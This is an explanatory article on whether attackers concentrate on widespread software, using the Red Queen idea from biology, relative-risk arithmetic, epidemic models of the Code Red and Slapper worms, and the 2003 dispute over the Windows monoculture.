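# Do attackers concentrate on the most common software? Platform share, worms and malware as a test of the Red Queen

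## What it would mean for attackers to favour the common platform

Most attacks on computers work only against particular software. A program that takes over machines running Microsoft Windows does nothing to a machine running Apple's macOS, so its writer has to choose a target first. A long-standing view in computer security is that attackers choose the most common software, since it offers the most victims for the same work, and that people who run less common software are safer for that reason alone. Biologists have a similar idea about parasites and their hosts. They have stated it precisely and tested it in experiments, so their work is a useful guide to what the claim about software would require.

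A *platform* is software that many machines share and that an attacker has to write for, such as an operating system, a web server or the content management system behind a website. Its *installed share* is the fraction of machines (or websites, or users) that run it. These fractions can differ a good deal. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is working code or input that uses it. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human action. IEEE's reference page *Worm* contrasts it with a virus, which has to attach itself to an existing program or file to spread.

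An exploit can take a great deal of skilled work to make but almost none to reuse. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) point out in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that when many machines run the same code, an attacker can earn as much or more from malware (malicious software) that costs less to develop.

### Parasites and common hosts

Negative frequency dependence means that a type does worse, per individual, the more common it is. Parasites can cause this if they are specific, meaning that a parasite that infects one type of host well infects other types badly. Natural selection then favours parasites that can infect the most common type, and hosts of a rare type escape much of the infection because few parasites infect them well. Ramirez and Gibson (2026), in *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction*, describe the support for this idea as substantial,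 but in their experiments on a nematode and a bacterium that infects it, temperature changed which bacteria attached to which hosts.

If the process continues, parasites adapt to the common type, that type declines, another becomes common, and the parasites follow. This cycle is called Red Queen dynamics, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The security researcher Dan Geer has borrowed the image for computing. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* distinguishes the cycle, in which types take turns at being common, from an arms race, in which each new favoured type sweeps through the entire population. Software makers constantly fix flaws and attackers find new ones, but that contest could continue indefinitely with one platform dominant throughout.

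The best-studied example is a freshwater snail from New Zealand and a fluke that sterilises it. Koskella and Lively (2009), in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*, kept populations of snail clones with or without the parasite for six generations. The clone that was most common at the start became more susceptible to the parasites and declined only in populations exposed to them. Dybdahl and Lively, in *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, followed one wild snail population for five years and found a delayed response, in which changes in a clone's share of the infections tracked the previous year's changes in its share of the population.

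### Why a count of attacks proves little

The testing institute AV-TEST counted 94,966 new malware samples for macOS in 2018, or 0.15% of all new malware that year (*Heightened threat scenario*, 2019). This share is weak evidence of a preference for other targets and a very poor measure of the risk to a Mac, because it does not account for how many Macs there were. It also counts samples rather than attacks, and one sample may reach a million machines while another reaches none. AV-TEST's running statistics page, *Malware*, puts the current intake at over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, many of them active only briefly.

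*Mind the denominator* (Jardine, 2018) compares such counts with crime statistics. People judge how dangerous a city is by its murders relative to its population, but many security figures are still raw counts.

Suppose that platform A runs on 90% of machines and platform B on the other 10%. If A receives 90% of the successful attacks, a machine running A is no more likely to fall than a machine running B. To compare them in general, take each platform's share of successful attacks, *a*, and its installed share, *s*. The relative risk of A is then

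(*a*<sub>A</sub> / *s*<sub>A</sub>) / (*a*<sub>B</sub> / *s*<sub>B</sub>).

The total number of attacks and the total number of machines cancel out, so shares are all one needs. If A receives 99% of the attacks, its relative risk is

(0.99 / 0.90) / (0.01 / 0.10) = 1.1 / 0.1 = 11.

In this example, A suffers 99 times as many attacks as B. A runs on nine times as many machines, which accounts for a factor of nine and leaves a factor of 11 to explain. When B is rare, small errors in the data can change this result a lot. If better records showed that B received 2% of the attacks instead of 1%, the relative risk would drop from 11 to about 5.4.

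Figures from the security company Surfshark (2026) allow the same calculation on real data. Its antivirus product logged 391,000 detections between January and July 2026. Windows users were 66% of its active users and accounted for 92% of detections, and macOS users made up the rest of both, so the relative risk of Windows is (0.92 / 0.66) / (0.08 / 0.34), or about 5.9. Many of these detections presumably record attacks that failed, though, so they can't be treated as successful attacks.

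### Four questions for any case

Even a sound relative risk answers only part of what the biological idea asks. There are four things to find out about a worm, a family of malware or a type of website:

1. Is the risk per machine higher on the commoner platform?
2. Is an uncommon platform safer than its own defences explain?
3. Do attackers move when installed shares change?
4. Do attacks reduce the dominant platform's share?

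If the more common platform carries more risk per machine, and differences in defence do not explain it, this is negative frequency dependence. The best evidence would follow one platform as its share rose or fell, because the idea concerns how a type fares as it becomes more common. Comparing two platforms at a single moment gives weaker evidence, because they will differ in much besides their share.

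The effect of defences is hard to separate out because the rate of successful attacks depends on both how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Geer et al. treat cyber risk as the product of threat (the chance that someone attacks), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and impact (the damage that follows). The claim that attackers favour the common platform is a claim about threat. In one of their examples, which concerns organisations rather than platforms, a small firm stops 75% of attacks and a large provider stops 99.9%. The large provider is about as likely to suffer a breach after 287 attacks as the small firm is after one. An observer who looked only at breaches would consider the two equally safe and miss that attackers had targeted the large provider 287 times as often. A relative risk, whether high or near 1, therefore does not show whether attackers care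 about size.

Red Queen dynamics require more than a penalty for being common. Attackers must also switch to the new common platform when shares change, and their attacks must help reduce the old platform's share. Attackers may well switch faster than parasites, because they can read a market report and change their plans, whereas a parasite population needs generations to adapt.

The other requirement looks much harder to meet in computing. The fluke sterilises the snail, so every infection removes a member of the common type from the breeding population. An infected Windows machine still runs Windows, and its owner will probably clean it and keep using it. A platform loses share only when people choose something else. As Geer and his co-authors note, people tend to adopt software that others already use, because much of its value lies in being able to connect with them. This strongly favours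 the leading platform, so attackers could concentrate on it for decades without dislodging it.

### Being a target and failing together

Writers on security often combine this worry with a separate one about correlated failure. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop machines. The report calls such an environment a monoculture, because most of the systems run apparently identical components and so share vulnerabilities. One attack can then work on nearly all of them, whether or not the attacker chose them for being common.

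A shared flaw can do wide damage even when there is no attacker and the flawed software does not have a dominant share. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Machines that fail independently and machines that fail together can have the same average risk. Suppose a million machines each have a 1% chance per year of falling to an attack. If they fail independently, about 10,000 fall every year. If they all share one flaw, nothing happens in most years, but about once a century all million fall at once. The long-run risk per machine is identical, so the relative risk between the two populations is exactly 1. Geer (2015) raised a related objection in a column on Jardine's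 earlier work. He agreed that rates are better than counts, but argued that where failures are occasionally enormous, an average from the quiet years misleads, because most days get better while a few are worse than ever.

If attackers single out the common platform, an owner who moves to a rare one becomes safer. If the only problem is that identical machines fail together, moving doesn't change the owner's own chance of failure, and variety benefits those who need some of the machines to keep working.

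A real incident can involve both a shared flaw and a platform chosen for its share. Geer and colleagues report that WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, reached about 200,000 devices in well over a hundred countries through one exploit for unpatched versions of Windows. That scale is good evidence of a shared flaw, but much weaker evidence that the attackers chose Windows for its share. It also gives no rate of attack per machine to compare with other systems.

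### What else could make the common platform look worse

The most obvious alternative explanation for a high relative risk is that the common platform is worse built than the other. Uniformity can also improve defences, which would lower the common platform's relative risk. The experts at the Air Force workshop distinguished attacks on flaws in the software, which a monoculture amplifies, from attacks on mistakes in setting up a machine. They expected a monoculture to reduce setup mistakes, because specialists can prepare one standard configuration with great care. They also believed that such mistakes were the main source of vulnerability at the time, although they had no data to confirm this.

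The value of the victims matters too. A thief who wants company payrolls will target whatever software payroll offices run, whether its market share is 90% or 20%. The CrowdStrike outage illustrates how unevenly value can be spread across machines. Microsoft attributed the broad disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by enterprises that run many critical services.

Users and administrators also differ in skill. Bruce Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert administrators. An uncommon platform could look safer than it is if it attracts enthusiasts who know it thoroughly, or more dangerous than it is if its staff spend most of their time on something else.

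The result also depends on where the observer collects the data. Tom's Guide (2020) reported that the antivirus company Malwarebytes had found an average of 11 threats per Mac in 2019 and 5.8 per Windows PC. That gives Windows a relative risk of about 0.5, the reverse of Surfshark's result. According to Malwarebytes' *2020 State of Malware Report* (2020), 2019 was the first year in which Macs had the higher average. The two companies measured different years and counted different things. Most of the Mac threats were adware and other unwanted programs, which are often only a nuisance. The data came only from Malwarebytes customers, and Windows Central's *Malwarebytes* (2020) adds that a person installing the product for the first time might have hundreds or thousands of detections left over from earlier years. If Mac owners tended to install it only after something had gone wrong, the average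 per Mac would rise without any change in what attackers did.

Comparing different kinds of attack within one company's data can avoid some of these problems. A trojan, a harmful program that poses as a legitimate one, has to run on the victim's platform. Phishing works by deceiving the person, so the operating system matters much less. In Surfshark's figures, trojans made up 46% of detections on Windows and 25% on macOS, while phishing made up 3% and 15%. Combined with each platform's share of users and detections, these percentages imply a relative risk for Windows compared with macOS of about 10.9 for trojans but only 1.2 or so for phishing. If the only difference were that Windows users were more careless, or that the product detected more on Windows, much of the same gap should appear for phishing. The comparison is rough, because the product may not catch phishing equally well on both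 systems. It also doesn't show whether attackers write fewer trojans for macOS or macOS stops more of them before the antivirus product can detect them.

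## Code Red in 2001 and the effect of prevalence on a worm's speed

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It attacked Microsoft's web server, IIS, a Windows program that answers requests for web pages. Several groups measured the outbreak in enough detail to work out how a worm's speed depends on how common its target is.

The security company eEye had published the flaw in IIS on 18 June, and Microsoft released a fix eight days later. A first version of the worm appeared around 12 July but spread slowly because every copy started its random-number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. The version of 19 July corrected this mistake. On each infected machine it ran 99 parallel threads. Each thread picked an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the Internet) at random, tried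 to connect to a web server there and, if it succeeded, sent a copy of the worm. At midnight UTC the copies stopped spreading, as programmed, and switched to attacking the White House website.

### How CAIDA counted the victims

A machine that picks addresses at random will often pick one with no computer behind it. Moore and Shannon (2001), of CAIDA, an Internet measurement group in San Diego, used this to count the worm's victims in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*. They monitored a block of addresses at the University of California, San Diego, that makes up 1/256 of the address space, and two much smaller blocks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. They treated a machine as infected if it tried to open a web connection to addresses in these blocks where no machine existed. In the full paper, *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy required at least two such attempts from each machine,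 to screen out stray traffic from other kinds of attack, and counted 359,104 infected machines.

The block was so large that a machine scanning six random addresses a second would hit it about every 43 seconds, so most new victims would show up almost at once. But at 16:30 UTC, when the outbreak was near its fastest, the university blocked the incoming traffic to relieve its network, and the researchers had to use a sampled record from a router instead. They saw a peak of more than 2,000 new victims a minute but couldn't tell how long it lasted.

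The number of addresses also only approximates the number of machines. Many providers give a machine a new address when it reconnects, which inflates any count that runs for several days. Between 2 and 16 August the group saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. The error over a single day should be much smaller. Several infected machines sharing one address would be counted as one, which would lower the count.

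### The Random Constant Spread model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with what they call the Random Constant Spread model. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines that the worm can reach, and *a* the proportion of them infected so far. The initial compromise rate, *K*, is the number of new machines that one infected machine takes over per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine it finds is still uninfected. Later on, a proportion *a* of the machines it finds already have the worm, so its rate falls to *K*(1 − *a*). There are *Na* infected machines, so the number of new infections in a short time *dt* is

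*N da* = (*N a*) *K* (1 − *a*) *dt*.

Dividing both sides by *N dt* gives

*da*/*dt* = *K a* (1 − *a*).

To solve this, collect the terms in *a* on one side, *da* / [*a*(1 − *a*)] = *K dt*, and integrate. The result is ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)] = *K*(*t* − *T*), which rearranges to

*a* = *e*<sup>*K*(*t* − *T*)</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*K*(*t* − *T*)</sup>).

Here *T* is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. This is the logistic curve, long used in the study of epidemics. Growth is close to exponential at first, is fastest at *T*, and then slows as uninfected machines become hard to find.

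Staniford and his co-authors fitted the curve to hourly counts of web probes at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and obtained *K* = 1.8 per hour and a *T* of just before 17:00 UTC. These values agree fairly well with CAIDA's observations. The outbreak began at about 10:00 UTC. Starting from a single machine, a worm with that *K* would infect half of 359,000 machines in about 7.1 hours (ln 359,000 divided by 1.8), or by about 17:00. The model's top speed is *NK*/4, or about 2,700 new victims a minute. CAIDA recorded a peak of more than 2,000 a minute, just as it lost its best source of data.

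The model leaves out patching during the outbreak and assumes that every infected machine scans at the same constant rate. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, point out that the number of scans fell during the last hours before midnight, which can't happen in a model where infected machines stay infected and keep scanning. Their model accounts for people patching, filtering and disconnecting machines as the day went on, and for the worm's traffic congesting the network and slowing its scanning. In it, Code Red had reached only about 60% of the susceptible machines online by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought that it had found nearly all of them. The dispute affects the estimate of how many machines were infected in total, but has little effect on *K*, which describes the early hours, when both models match the data.

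### Where prevalence enters

Staniford and colleagues remark that the speed of the outbreak depends only on *K* and not on the number of machines. This is true once *K* is fixed, but *K* itself depends on the number of machines. Internet addresses at the time were 32 bits long, so there were 2<sup>32</sup> of them, or about 4.3 billion. If *N* of those addresses lead to a vulnerable machine, a random scan finds one with probability *N*/2<sup>32</sup>. For a worm that makes *s* scans per hour from each infected machine,

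*K* = *s* × *N* / 2<sup>32</sup>.

With 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one scan in 12,000 succeeds. A *K* of 1.8 then requires about 21,500 scans an hour, or six a second. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* give the same rate for Code Red. The match would mean little if the figure in the slides came from the same fit, but connection timeouts provide another rough check. According to Zou and colleagues, a connection attempt timed out after 21 seconds. If every attempt had timed out, 99 threads would have made 4.7 scans a second. Quick refusals would have raised that rate, so six a second is plausible.

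Moore and his colleagues at CAIDA, however, observed about 11 probes a second. At that rate, a *K* of 1.8 implies only about 195,000 vulnerable machines, well short of the 359,000 counted over the day. Perhaps many of the 359,000 were switched off for part of the day, so they were not all reachable at the same time.

While growth is exponential, the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / *K* hours, or about 23 minutes for *K* = 1.8. Published estimates are longer, at about 40 minutes in the slides and 37 in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). A doubling time of 37 minutes would mean a *K* of about 1.1, and a worm starting from one machine would have taken more than 11 hours to reach the halfway point. That is too long to fit the data of 19 July, unless the worm's author launched it from many machines at once.

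The formula can show how Code Red would have spread on a rarer platform. The table keeps the scan rate at six a second and changes only the number of vulnerable machines. The 14 hours are roughly how long Code Red had before its cutoff.

| Vulnerable machines | *K* (per hour) | Doubling time | Infected after 14 hours, from one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 8 minutes | nearly all |
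| 359,000 | 1.8 | 23 minutes | nearly all |
| 140,000 | 0.7 | 59 minutes | about 17,000 (12%) |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours | about 4 (0.02%) |

The risk per machine differs greatly between the second row and the last, although the worm is the same and nobody has chosen a target for its popularity. A worm that spreads by random scanning therefore puts machines on common platforms at greater risk, even if its author picked the platform at random. This form of negative frequency dependence comes from contagion rather than from any preference among attackers.

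Rarity gives a platform's owners only extra time, because the worm in this model eventually infects every vulnerable machine, however few there are. That time is valuable if they use it to patch or clean their machines. Zou and colleagues discuss an older epidemic model, due to Kermack and McKendrick, in which infected individuals recover or die at a steady rate. An outbreak can grow in that model only if the number of susceptible individuals is above a threshold. For a scanning worm, this means that each infected machine must on average find more than one new victim before someone cleans it. In the last row of the table, finding one victim takes about ten hours, so owners who cleaned infected machines within a working day would stop the worm. Moore, Paxson and their co-authors report that attackers regarded populations of 20,000 or fewer as poor targets for scanning worms until the far faster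 Slammer worm of January 2003 changed that view.

Installed share is also an imperfect guide to *K*, which depends on the number of vulnerable machines among the addresses scanned. A platform with 10% of 100 million machines offers a worm as many targets as one with 100% of 10 million. A platform with a large share may offer very few if its owners are diligent about security.

Density can also vary from one network to another. On 4 August 2001 an unrelated worm, which its author had named Code Red II, began to spread through the same flaw in IIS. It sent half its scans to the block of about 17 million addresses around the infected machine, three in eight to a smaller block of about 65,000 within it, and only one in eight to a random address anywhere on the Internet. Moore and colleagues suggest that this helped the worm spread because machines on one network are more likely to run the same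 software. An office full of identical machines could therefore be a dense target for such a worm even if the platform were rare worldwide.

### The return of the worm on 1 August

Some infected machines had inaccurate clocks and kept spreading Code Red after its cutoff. A second outbreak began on 1 August, when the worm's code allowed it to spread again. The two outbreaks were close to a natural experiment, because the program was the same and the main known difference was that owners had had 11 days to patch their machines.

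Staniford and colleagues fitted the second outbreak with a *K* of about 0.7. If each copy still scanned at the same rate, the number of vulnerable machines must have fallen in the same proportion as *K*. They concluded that the number of vulnerable machines was slightly under 40% of July's, which would be about 140,000.

CAIDA's figures suggest a smaller drop. Every day from 24 July, it tested 10,000 addresses, picked at random from the July victims, to see whether the machines were still vulnerable. Only 32% had a patch before 1 August, and the figure rose to 64% only after the worm had returned. On 1 August CAIDA counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 77% of the July total. The Internet survey company Netcraft (2001) found a much steeper fall. Among secure IIS sites that it tested for the first time, the proportion vulnerable to Code Red fell from about 35% in July to 2% in August. But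 Netcraft tested only a few hundred systems a month, and people who seek out a security test are probably quicker to patch than most.

If 68% of the original machines were still vulnerable, *K* should have been about 1.2, not 0.7. Something besides patching probably also slowed the worm. Moore and colleagues mention that some Internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic in both directions. This would have protected machines without fixing them and held back scans from infected customers. The time of day may have mattered too, since the second outbreak began at midnight UTC and many of the machines were on only during office hours.

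So the 40% figure is an uncertain estimate of how many machines remained vulnerable. It is much more certain that the same worm spread more slowly when it could reach fewer vulnerable machines, as the formula for *K* requires. The experiment gives no information about why the worm's author chose IIS, because the target was the same both times.

### Did the author pick a common target?

Staniford and colleagues expected worm authors to study "highly homogeneous, highly deployed services" with particular care, because widespread software gives a worm both more speed and more victims. Code Red seems at first to be a counterexample, because it attacked Microsoft's web server rather than the most common one, Apache, a free server that ran mostly on Unix-like systems such as Linux. In Netcraft's survey for the month of the outbreak, reported in The Register's *Netcraft's July 2001 Web Survey* (2001),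 Apache had 58.7% of sites and Microsoft had 25.9%.

However, these are shares of websites, and a hosting company can put thousands of sites on one computer, so a few large hosts can distort the figures. In the same survey, Microsoft's share of sites rose by 5.5 percentage points in one month, mainly because two large American installations had converted to its software. Its share of active sites rose by only 1.8 points.

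Netcraft also estimated the number of computers, using technical similarities in the traffic from different addresses to tell when they belonged to the same machine. The Register's *Netcraft posts June 2001 Web survey* (2001) reports that in March, Windows ran on 49.2% of the computers behind public websites, Linux on 28.5% and Sun's Solaris on 7.6%. Apache was popular with hosting companies, which put many sites on each machine, while Windows was popular with people who ran their own machines. Webster (2001), *Netcraft Web Server Survey Results for September Out*, gives almost the same figure for Windows in September, 49.6%.

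For a scanning worm, counting computers is clearly better than counting sites, because the worm looks for machines at addresses and can infect a computer with a thousand sites only once. The share of sites might be the right measure for someone who wants to deface as many web pages as possible. Windows was the most common system when counted by computer, which is consistent with the prediction.

Even this count includes machines that Code Red could not infect, because the exploit worked only on Windows 2000. Permeh and Maiffret of eEye explain that it relied on a memory location that was correct only on that version, and that on the older Windows NT the attacked process crashed. According to Netcraft, 25% of the web computers with a Microsoft operating system ran Windows 2000 in March 2001. That is about 12% of all web computers, less than half of Linux's share. According to a Kaspersky Lab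 analysis in Virus Bulletin, the worm could infect only machines with the version of a system library that came with the original release of Windows 2000, which ruled out machines with either of the first two service packs.

However, many of the victims were not in Netcraft's survey. CAIDA could identify the type of only about a fifth of the machines infected in August, and most of these were on home broadband or dial-up connections. Machines whose names marked them as web servers made up 0.5% of the total. The number of infected machines rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening. Moore and colleagues suspect that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. A survey of public websites would have missed such machines, so even the better of Netcraft's two measures is only a rough guide to how common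 Code Red's target was.

Another, simpler explanation for the choice of IIS is that a serious flaw in it had just become public. The worm's author did not have to search the most common platform for a vulnerability, because eEye had already found and described one. Other worms that year attacked different software. Moore and colleagues list the Ramen worm of January 2001, which attacked two versions of Red Hat Linux, and the Lion worm of March, which attacked BIND, a program that translates Internet names into addresses. None of this contradicts the prediction, since eEye may have examined IIS because it was so widely used, but one worm on one popular platform is weak evidence for the prediction.

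### The Apache worms of 2002

In June 2002, a year after Code Red, Apache's developers had to fix a serious flaw in the way it handled certain requests. Prettejohn (2002), in *June 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, wrote that administrators had upgraded well over six million sites within a week but that about 14 million were still potentially vulnerable. Apache then had 59.7% of all sites and Microsoft had 29.0%. A worm appeared at the end of the month but had almost no effect.

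This worm, Scalper, attacked Apache only on FreeBSD, one of the less common relatives of Unix. Chait (2002), in *Worm Exploits Apache Flaw*, reports that it targeted FreeBSD 4.5 with a handful of Apache versions, though the underlying exploit could have worked on several operating systems. Lemos (2002), in *Apache worm barely squirms*, identified only one confirmed victim, a server at a Baltic technology company. A researcher at the antivirus company Symantec told him that few computers were at risk because FreeBSD was a minor system. Arce and Levy (2003), in *An Analysis of the Slapper Worm*, also suggest that FreeBSD's small installed base limited the worm's spread, though they allow that the worm's crude communication system may have been the cause.

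Scalper fits the formula for *K* well. Apache's 60% share of websites was almost irrelevant, since the worm's platform was a particular combination of web server and operating system. The worm's author either did not care how common the target was or used whatever exploit was available. Arce and Levy note that the code was already on security mailing lists.

In September 2002 somebody adapted Scalper to attack Linux. The new worm, Slapper, used a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many Apache servers used for encrypted connections. Its author included attack code for at least six Linux distributions and nine minor versions of Apache, which made the target population much larger than Scalper's, as one would expect of an attacker who wanted to infect many machines. Slapper had to handle many different builds of the same programs, whereas Code Red needed only one memory location for all its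 victims. A share of "Linux" or "Apache" can therefore overstate how easy the software is to attack.

Estimates of Slapper's size vary, but all are far below Code Red's. Arce and Levy cite press reports of 6,000 to 16,000 machines. Neowin's *slapper worm slows to a crawl* reports it levelling off at about 7,000, and a press report on the Information Security News mailing list gives 30,000 or more. According to figures from the security company F-Secure in Help Net Security's *Reverse Engineered Slapper Worm* (2002), the public web had over a million active OpenSSL installations, and Slapper had infected just over 6,000 servers after nearly 40 hours. F-Secure added that Code Red had infected only a couple of hundred in a similar time. That comparison must refer to Code Red's faulty first version, since the second infected 359,000 machines in less than half that time.

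Steady growth from one machine to 6,000 in 40 hours needs a *K* of only about 0.2. With a million vulnerable machines and Code Red's scan rate, *K* would have been 5. Either Slapper could not infect most of the million, or it must have scanned much less effectively than Code Red, and probably both were true. According to an advisory from the security response centre CERT/CC (2002), the worm needed Linux on an Intel processor, Apache with its encryption module, and an old version of OpenSSL with an outdated protocol switched on. It also chose a network at random and then scanned it address by address.

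The risks from the two worms can be compared very roughly. One infected between 6,000 and 30,000 of a million installations, or 0.6% to 3%. The other, Code Red, infected at least 18% of IIS servers if fewer than two million were online in July 2001, as Zou and colleagues assumed. On these figures, the risk per server was roughly 6 to 30 times as high for IIS. However, the denominators are guesses, and each worm infected only one platform, so the ratio compares two outbreaks rather than the general safety of the two platforms.

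Differences in defence could explain much of the gap. Apache's administrators reacted quickly to the June flaw, although the figure of six million sites overstates how many of them acted, because a hosting company can upgrade thousands of sites at once. In late July, the patched share of the machines that Code Red had already infected rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. People who did not know they were running a web server had no reason to patch it.

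Mikko (2012) described Slapper as the largest Linux worm of its time in *Slapper*, a look back on F-Secure's blog. By 2012 most web servers ran Linux, yet he recalled that malware had hardly troubled Linux users for years, until Android phones made it a large-scale problem. His account is a recollection, not a count of attacks per machine. If he is right, Linux came to run most web servers without attracting a worm outbreak as large as Code Red, which counts against the idea that a large installed share is enough to attract attackers.

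## The 2003 dispute over the Windows monopoly

On 24 September 2003, a few weeks after the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows, seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which blamed such outbreaks on Microsoft's dominance. They argued that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same worms at the same time. They wanted governments to end this monoculture, by regulation if necessary.

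The lead author, Dan Geer, was chief technology officer of the security company @stake. His co-authors were Charles Pfleeger, Bruce Schneier, John Quarterman, Perry Metzger, Rebecca Bace and Peter Gutmann. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun Microsystems and Oracle, published the report. The CCIA had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft and later pressed the European Union to act. Geer said that the seven had written the report on their own initiative and that nobody had funded it, according to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003).

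The day after the report was published, @stake, which did business with Microsoft, announced that Geer no longer worked there. Mark (2003), in *Fired or Resigned?*, reported that neither side would say whether he had been dismissed, and that Microsoft denied any part in it. An @stake official then anonymously confirmed the dismissal to Computerworld and said Geer should have known Microsoft was a client. @stake's research director, Chris Wysopal, accepted the report's basic premise that using a mix of technologies carries less risk than using one, but found the report one-sided. Two trade groups that counted Microsoft as a member also attacked it. One said it served Microsoft's competitors, and the other said it blamed software for a problem of human behaviour.

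### Why backups do not stop a cascade

Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society only by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or by cascading from one machine to the next. Governments can concentrate their defences around a few unique targets, but not around millions of desktops whose owners know little about security. A worm spreads easily among those desktops because infecting the next one takes little guesswork.

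The usual protection against failure is redundancy, or keeping spare copies. Suppose a service needs only one of its three servers to work, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, all three will fail on the same day once in a million days. But if one exploit works on all three and the attacker can reach them all, the two spares add no protection. "CyberInsecurity" concluded that only different software protects against a cascade, much as a farmer who grows several crops doesn't lose all of them to one blight.

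*CyberInsecurity* attributed the monoculture to lock-in. People needed Microsoft Office because everyone they exchanged documents with used it, and Office tied them to Windows. Microsoft strengthened the tie by integrating its programs so tightly that no part was easy to replace. The paper argued that this integration also made the software more complex, that complex software has more flaws, and that beyond a certain point every repair tends to introduce a new one. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September that year, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm had been out for six months when the worm appeared.

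"CyberInsecurity" cited market figures as evidence of Windows' dominance. The research company IDC put Windows at 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com put its market share above 97%. The IDC figure is a share of one year's sales, not of machines in use. This hardly matters for the argument about cascades, because at either figure a desktop computer reached by a worm will nearly always be running Windows.

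Almost all of this argument is about correlated failure. Even if a worm's author had chosen Windows at random, the worm would have spread just as far, and a mixture of systems would have limited the damage just as well.

### Fifteen to 35 times as many flaws

The report also estimates that Microsoft's operating systems should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as their competitors. This estimate is based on the amount of code, not on a count of flaws. The report starts from what it calls consensus estimates, for which it gives no source, that Microsoft's systems contained four to six times as much code. It then applies a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, which gives 16 to 36, and assumes that flaws are proportional to complexity.

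Most of the estimate comes from the squaring. If flaws grew in proportion to the code, the ratio would be between four and six. The authors also applied their rule inconsistently. They calculated correctly that 35% annual growth in Windows NT's code meant about 80% more complexity. For Internet Explorer, they calculated that 220% growth meant 380% more complexity, which is right only if the code grew *to* 220% of its previous size each year, not *by* 220%.

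The estimate makes it harder to show that attackers prefer common software. If Windows really had 15 times as many flaws as its rivals, it would probably suffer more successful attacks per machine even if attackers ignored how common it was.

### Geer's claim about targets

The idea that virus writers chose Windows for its popularity predated the 2003 report. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes an early 2002 letter to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, in which two biologists wrote that virus producers had seen an opportunity in the worldwide preference for Windows. Mark reported that when Geer presented the 2003 report in Washington, he said Microsoft's near-monopoly of government business would keep its software the number one target.

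Geer made the claim more generally in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, a column for the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* (Geer, 2003). He wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop "draws a near-monopoly of the attacks". He said that "real data shows" this, but cited no dataset and gave no figures.

Without figures, the claim could be true even if attackers had no preference. The table shows the risk of Windows relative to all other desktop systems combined, for the two market shares in the 2003 report and several shares of successful attacks that could be called a near-monopoly.

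| Windows' share of successful attacks | Relative risk if Windows has 94% of desktops | Relative risk if Windows has 97% of desktops |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 97% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 64 | 31 |

A Windows machine could be half as likely to be compromised as another machine, equally likely, or more than 60 times as likely. Determining which is true would require very precise figures for both shares.

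Geer used the Red Queen in the column to describe the cost of upkeep. Farmers who plant a single crop need more and more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance, and must run faster and faster to stay in the same place. In computing, he argued, the labour of system administrators hides this cost. His version resembles an arms race more than the biological cycle, since no other platform becomes common and attackers never have to switch.

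Geer came closer to the biological idea in a debate with Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at a conference in Boston in June 2004. In his prepared text, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), he said that predators force their prey to diversify, and offered as evidence that machine rooms were more diverse than desktops. But servers may be more diverse for other reasons, such as having more varied jobs and more expert buyers. He also treated the idea that lessons from nature apply to computing as the null hypothesis. This conveniently left his opponents to disprove it, but it doesn't show how often attackers chose Windows because it was common.

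In a December 2005 column, *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer estimated that attackers controlled perhaps 15% of all desktops. He used an estimate from the security company Symantec that attackers were adding 30,000 machines a day to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and assumed that there were 200 million PCs worldwide and that owners took 100 days to repair a hijacked machine. He remarked that the result felt high. It was ten times too high, because 30,000 a day for 100 days is three million machines, or 1.5% of 200 million. Even the corrected figure does not include separate rates for Macs or Linux machines to compare with Windows. Geer also wrote that there had been no great rush to diversify since 2003. The US Department of Homeland Security, whose chief information officer had faced questions about monoculture in Congress, had ended up with more than 200,000 desktops,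 all running Microsoft software.

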